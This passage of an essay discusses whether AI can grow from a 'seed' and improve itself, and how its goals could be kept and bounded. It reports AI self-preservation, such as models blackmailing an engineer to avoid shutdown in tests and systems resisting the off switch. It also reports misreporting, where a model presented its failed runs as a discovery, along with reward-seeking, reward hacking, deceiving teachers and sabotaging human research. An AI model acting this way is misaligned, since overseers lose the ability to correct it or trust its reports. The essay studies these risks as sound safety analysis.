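In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that language models succeed because people have already solved the hard part of each problem. Roitblat calls this "anthropogenic debt" and lists 17 things that people contribute, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the training task, the choice of problems, the measures of progress and the prompt. The only contribution listed for the machine is adjusting the parameters.

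The length of the lists matters little because their items differ so much in size. The number of layers is a single figure in a settings file, while "adjustment of parameters" covers a trillion numbers and everything the model has learned. A system can also depend on others and still be generally intelligent, as children are. Evolution determined the layout of a child's brain, and adults choose the child's lessons and mark the exams.

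Roitblat's better argument is that a general intelligence must be able to frame problems itself. In a well-structured problem, such as chess, someone has already specified the possible moves and the test of success. Most problems in life are ill-structured. A city that floods, for example, has to decide whether its problem is the sea level, the height of its buildings or the lack of a barrier before anyone can calculate a solution.

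Some problems also need an insight that no series of small improvements leads to. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a draughtboard after two opposite corners are cut off. Someone could test arrangements for years without noticing that each domino must cover one black square and one red. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which the dominoes cannot cover. Roitblat predicted that models would be able to repeat insights they had read about but not solve insight problems to which nobody knew the answer.

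Models refuted that prediction in 2026 by settling questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. Those results do not refute the point about framing, because mathematicians had already stated most of the questions precisely, and a proof-checker can test an answer. Roitblat also warns that passing a test does not show whether the method was general or specific to the test. That is true of any single test, but a test-specific method is a poor explanation when one model does well on many kinds of new problem.

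Paid work is a more demanding test because clients seldom supply a scoring rule. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and measures how often human judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The client still defines the project, but AI agents are quickly overcoming whatever made these tasks hard for them a year earlier.

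### Models that do AI research

Models could take over most of the items on Roitblat's list if they could do AI research, which they have begun to do. In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to write and improve programs. It made one important calculation in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which shortened the training overall by 1%. In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent experiment for about two days on nanochat, whose training code he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried some 700 changes to the code and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%.

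In both cases, people chose the goal and provided a reliable way to verify progress, either the speed of a calculation or the model's prediction error. The agents were improving a seed, but they were solving well-structured problems.

Companies now describe a much larger role for their models. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. The newsletter's own testers found it a fully capable AI engineer. According to a headline in Linford's newsletter issue *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of its new code. But writing code is only part of research, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

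The research group Epoch AI tested models on such work, using its own office tasks and the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. But Claude Fable 5.1 did the chart-making task acceptably so often that Epoch dropped it from the test and partly automated the job.

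By November the best average was 82%, from Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) still found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This bias is a serious handicap for a system meant to improve itself, because the system would judge its own changes poorly.

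Epoch studies trends in AI and does not train large models, so this is indirect evidence about research inside the leading companies. But the weaknesses it found were in framing a question and recognising what matters, as we would expect from Roitblat's argument. They are also a matter of degree, since a system that meets four fifths of a professional standard is already doing some of this work, and people make the same mistakes.

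Language models that do AI research could eventually help Silver and Sutton by designing a small program that learns from experience alone, without reading anything people wrote. That program would be a small seed by any count, but the search for it would have drawn on the whole human record, just as the search for the genome drew on billions of years of evolution.

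## Can what grows from a seed be predicted and bounded?

People who rely on a system grown from a seed will want to know what it might do. They could try to predict its behaviour or to bound it, which means ruling out certain kinds of behaviour whatever else the system does. Bounding is sometimes much easier. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's next move without doing a similar amount of computation, but its programmers can guarantee that the move will be legal, because AlphaZero chooses only from the legal moves, which a short piece of code can list for any position.

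No method can predict what every program will do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. Engineers can still check particular programs and write ones that are easier to check. But the designers of a seed can check only the seed, and most of what the grown system does depends on what it has learned since. A short piece of code also can't identify harm as reliably as it can identify a legal chess move.

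### A core that the system cannot rewrite

AERA's designers nevertheless think growing a system from a seed can make it safer. Nivel and colleagues describe three bounds on such a system: its mission, which includes constraints as well as goals; a protected core, which manages the system's goals and which the system can never rewrite; and its limited time, memory and knowledge. Lenat's experience with Eurisko supports having a protected core, because Eurisko's heuristics could edit any safeguard outside one.

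Nivel and colleagues do not promise exact prediction, because a system may behave differently when a situation recurs if it has learned something in between. They therefore restrict AERA to missions that don't require strict determinism. AERA also weighs people's instructions against what it knows, which is worrying in a powerful machine because it might decide against an instruction to stop. Designers could put obedience to a stop command in the protected core, but the system would lose some autonomy.

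In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) developed these ideas into a broader class of systems, "experience-based AI", with AERA as the first example. They were responding partly to proposals like the Gödel machine. They doubt that proving each change beneficial would make a machine safe, because the goal used in the proof might be flawed, and the proof would then only guarantee that the machine pursues the wrong goal very well.

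They rely on experience instead. In a 2017 talk, Steunebrink listed five properties that every self-modification should have:

- **Fine-grained:** each change is small.
- **Additive:** it adds to existing knowledge and does not overwrite it.
- **Tentative:** it has little influence at first.
- **Rated over time:** the system keeps score of how well it works.
- **Revertible:** the system can undo it.

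AERA already handles new models in roughly this way. These rules protect a system against errors, but a model can be accurate and still lead to harm. A hospital robot might learn that patients stop calling for help when someone unplugs their call buttons. This model is accurate, so it would get a high rating, and if the robot's goal were to keep the ward quiet, it might unplug the buttons.

Constraints are meant to prevent this. A constraint describes a state that the robot must avoid, such as a patient in danger without help. Before committing to a subgoal, the robot simulates the consequences and rejects the subgoal if they violate a constraint. But the simulation relies on models the robot has learned. If it has not learned that an unplugged button can leave a patient without help, a plan to unplug the button will pass the check. The protected core can keep the constraint's wording intact,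 but what the robot has learned determines which situations it applies the constraint to.

Steunebrink recognises this problem. In the 2017 talk, he said the crux of AI safety is getting a system to understand how chains of actions and events lead to violations of ethical constraints. The 2016 paper concedes that careful programming cannot stop a system from getting around its goals by more sophisticated means, such as altering its own hardware.

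### Teaching before the deadline

Because so much depends on what the system learns, Steunebrink gives more responsibility to its teachers than to its programmers. *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016) describes the plan as a kind of childhood in which people can observe and correct the system while the stakes are still low. Teachers would alternate lessons with tests, and after each test they could move on to the next lesson, repeat the last one or go back to the design stage.

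The tests are supposed to reveal understanding as well as performance. For example, a system that sees an upside-down table might say only whether it is a table. It would show much more understanding if it said that someone could turn the object over and use it as a table, and more still if it climbed on a table to reach a high shelf without anyone suggesting it.

Tests should also include tasks that the system can complete only by coming close to breaking a rule. For example, the hospital robot might have to deliver medicine quickly through a crowded corridor. Teachers would see whether it slows down for patients when it is late and whether it reports that it may not be able to meet both requirements.

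Steunebrink argues that the time for this teaching is limited, because people can control a system directly only while they are at least as powerful as it is. After that, the system has to control itself, so its values must be stable before it can stop someone, by force or persuasion, from pressing the off switch.

Nobody knows when the deadline is, because the teachers might not notice when the system becomes able to deceive them. It might then pass their tests without sharing their values. The teachers would also have to get the values right by then, because a badly chosen constraint that they could have corrected earlier might become permanent.

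None of this has had a serious test. S1 learned to conduct an interview, a task that gave it no reason to break a constraint, and the 2016 paper reports no experiments. Steunebrink told Davey that a lot of work remained on how to teach ethical values and test for them.

AERA has one practical advantage over a neural network, which is that each of its models is a small piece of readable code, so an engineer could trace which models led to a particular plan. But with thousands of models, reading each one would not reveal everything they might do together, just as programmers can read every line of a large program and still miss its bugs.

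### Carrying goals through a rewrite

S1's learning procedures never changed, which made its core easy to protect. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is more ambitious. If it can rewrite all its code, every new version has to preserve its goals. A locked core may not ensure this, because a system that writes programs could write a better AI from scratch, and the new AI would have a locked core only if the old one included one.

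Yudkowsky expects a capable system to *try* to keep its goals. His illustration is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee that people would die as a result. But trying does not guarantee success, and small risks add up over many rewrites. The table gives the probability that the original goals survive, if each rewrite carries the same independent risk and nobody repairs the damage:

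| Chance that one rewrite preserves the goals | After 10 rewrites | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A computer can easily copy the text of a goal without error, but there is a risk that the concepts that give the text its meaning will change. If a new version of the hospital robot divides the world into different categories, its designers have to find out what "patient" and "danger" now correspond to.

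A system might try to avoid this risk by proving that its successor is safe. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this. Suppose a machine acts only when a formal system T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor in general, it has to prove within T that

if T proves an action safe, then the action is safe.

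By a 1955 theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T can prove such a statement about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The machine would therefore have to check all its successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a faster one. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but each later successor would then need a weaker system than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle but no complete solution.

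Despite the theorem, a machine can still rely on good evidence instead of proof, as engineers do and as Steunebrink recommends. But each rewrite then carries some risk, which makes the figures in the table relevant.

### Salib's argument

A system that understood this risk might decide not to improve itself. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this is likely. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" to mean only that an AI would act as if it had these states.

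Salib argues that a more capable AI with different goals would threaten the weaker AI that created it, for the same reasons that it would threaten people. This challenges the common expectation that any AI with a goal will improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. For example, an AI rewarded in training for making paper clips might make them by bending metal and come to value bending metal for its own sake. If it then trained a stronger successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would be better at making paper clips, but the first AI would see it as a rival that uses up the metal it wants to bend.

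Training has produced mistaken goals of this kind. Salib describes an AI that learned to collect keys and open chests in a game that rewarded it only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

The first AI could not easily copy its goals into its successor, because in a neural network they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret. It would have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Salib thinks an AI is likely to gain three abilities in order of difficulty: first recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, then building a better AI, and only later aligning it. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore prefer to wait before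 building a successor, and progress would level off for a time, giving people a chance to solve alignment first.

Salib grants that people might keep improving AI themselves, and that competition might push AIs to improve themselves even if each would rather not. AIs might cooperate to resist this, even by sabotaging human research. That would offer little reassurance, because an AI that can sabotage its makers' work is already out of their control.

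Models have so far helped to build better models when people asked them to, and the expected levelling off has not appeared. Salib's argument is about AIs that pursue their own goals, so this does not refute it, but it shows that progress does not depend on such an AI's agreement.

The assumption that alignment comes last is also uncertain. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models, and did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But existing tests measure these problems well, and it is much harder to measure whether a more capable successor has the right goals.

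Salib's argument applies least to a system like AERA. AERA's highest goals are written in readable code, so it could copy them exactly, and it improves by small, reversible steps without building a rival. A well-protected core might therefore remove a reason for the system to avoid improving itself.

### Do early lessons last?

No seed system has grown far enough to test these arguments. Language models offer some evidence about whether values instilled early survive later training and apply to new situations.

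In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. For example, a model working as an agent might learn that an engineer was about to shut it down, and blackmail the engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4:

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour in the tests |
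|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A much larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Examples of good advice to *people* facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the larger set with a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI in them faced no dilemma itself. They also improved behaviour more in a broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on situations like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than later models in very different situations. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of good values if the training resembled the test, and Steunebrink's teachers should also be wary of such results.

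Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the benefits would last through training that rewards cheating.

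Early training can also change what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical final training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had earlier been trained on. This supports the idea that a good starting point matters, even when it does not determine the result.

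Reinforcement learning can greatly change how common a behaviour is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict these changes. In each batch of training, a behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, grows by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage (how far they score above average), and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. Suppose a model gives careful answers in 40% of its attempts, with an average advantage of 0.1, and exploits a loophole in 5%, with an advantage of 1. The products are 0.04 and 0.05, so the loophole gains weight faster despite being much rarer. A prediction based only on how common each behaviour was before training would be wrong. The report's predictions improved when they included the advantage.

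### Pleasing the grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader will reward and do that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model might decline to cheat on a programming task only because it expects the grader to notice. Its teachers would see good behaviour and could easily misjudge what it would do when nobody was checking.

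In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect, so the effect may depend on the model or how it was trained.

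Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why traits become more common in reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model.

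Varied training can also favour good traits. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved behaviour in situations it did not cover. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations led to broad improvements. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker ones on others. Varied training probably spreads whatever behaviour is rewarded in every situation, so its effect depends heavily on whether the rewards favour honesty or only the appearance of it.

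### What carries over to a seed

These findings do not transfer directly to AERA. A language model's values and knowledge share the same parameters, so any training can change both. AERA's highest goals are separate from what it learns, and reinforcement learning cannot gradually alter them.

But AERA could learn to satisfy its goals in ways its designers didn't intend, even if the goals stay exactly as they wrote them. S1 counted an interviewer's "thank you" as evidence of success. A more capable system might discover that flattery or pressure also produces a "thank you", and its models of how to do this would get high ratings because they worked.

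Kutasov and colleagues' most successful method may be unavailable to a young seed system. Explaining why blackmail is wrong helps a model that has already read a great deal about shame, trust and punishment. A system that starts with a few commands and categories has to learn these concepts before it can understand the explanation. Its teachers would have to rely on rewards, rules and examples for longer, although the system would be less capable during this time.

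The evidence on reward-seeking is most relevant to the plans of Silver and Sutton, whose agents would learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. A general agent of this kind needs very varied experience, and Apollo Research expects reward-seeking to spread under that condition. It is harder for an agent to manipulate measurements from the world, such as a user's heart rate, than to flatter a human grader, but it could still tamper with the sensor.

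### The dispute over limits

AI that builds better AI became a political question in 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises an essay in which Anthropic describes a progression from people writing all the code, to AI agents that delegate work to other agents, to AI that designs and trains its own successors.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. In November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90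 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

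Opponents of these limits include David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Reuters reported in November that Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The magazine *Reason* objected in a headline that the Sanders bill would criminalise today's AI.

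The objection about competitors is reasonable, because large companies can afford risk assessments more easily than small ones. But it concerns who should bear the cost, and does not show that the risk is small. The concern about China is strongest against limits that only one country adopts, which is why the open letter calls for an international effort.

Both sides mainly have large language models in mind, and some of the proposals would fit a seed system poorly. A waiting period between models is easy to define when a company trains each one separately, but a system that never stops learning has no obvious point to wait. Officials who look for large training runs might also miss a small seed that needed little hardware. In 2017, Steunebrink raised a related objection to a draft principle requiring any AI that modifies its own algorithms to keep "verifiable safety of the full new system".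 He called this approach wrong and unsafe. For AERA, it would mean verifying the whole system again every time it learned something.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would also have to define it. Neither AlphaEvolve nor the Darwin Gödel Machine is close to an AI that designs its successor without people, but a broad definition could cover both. A law with a narrow definition might not apply until such an AI already existed.
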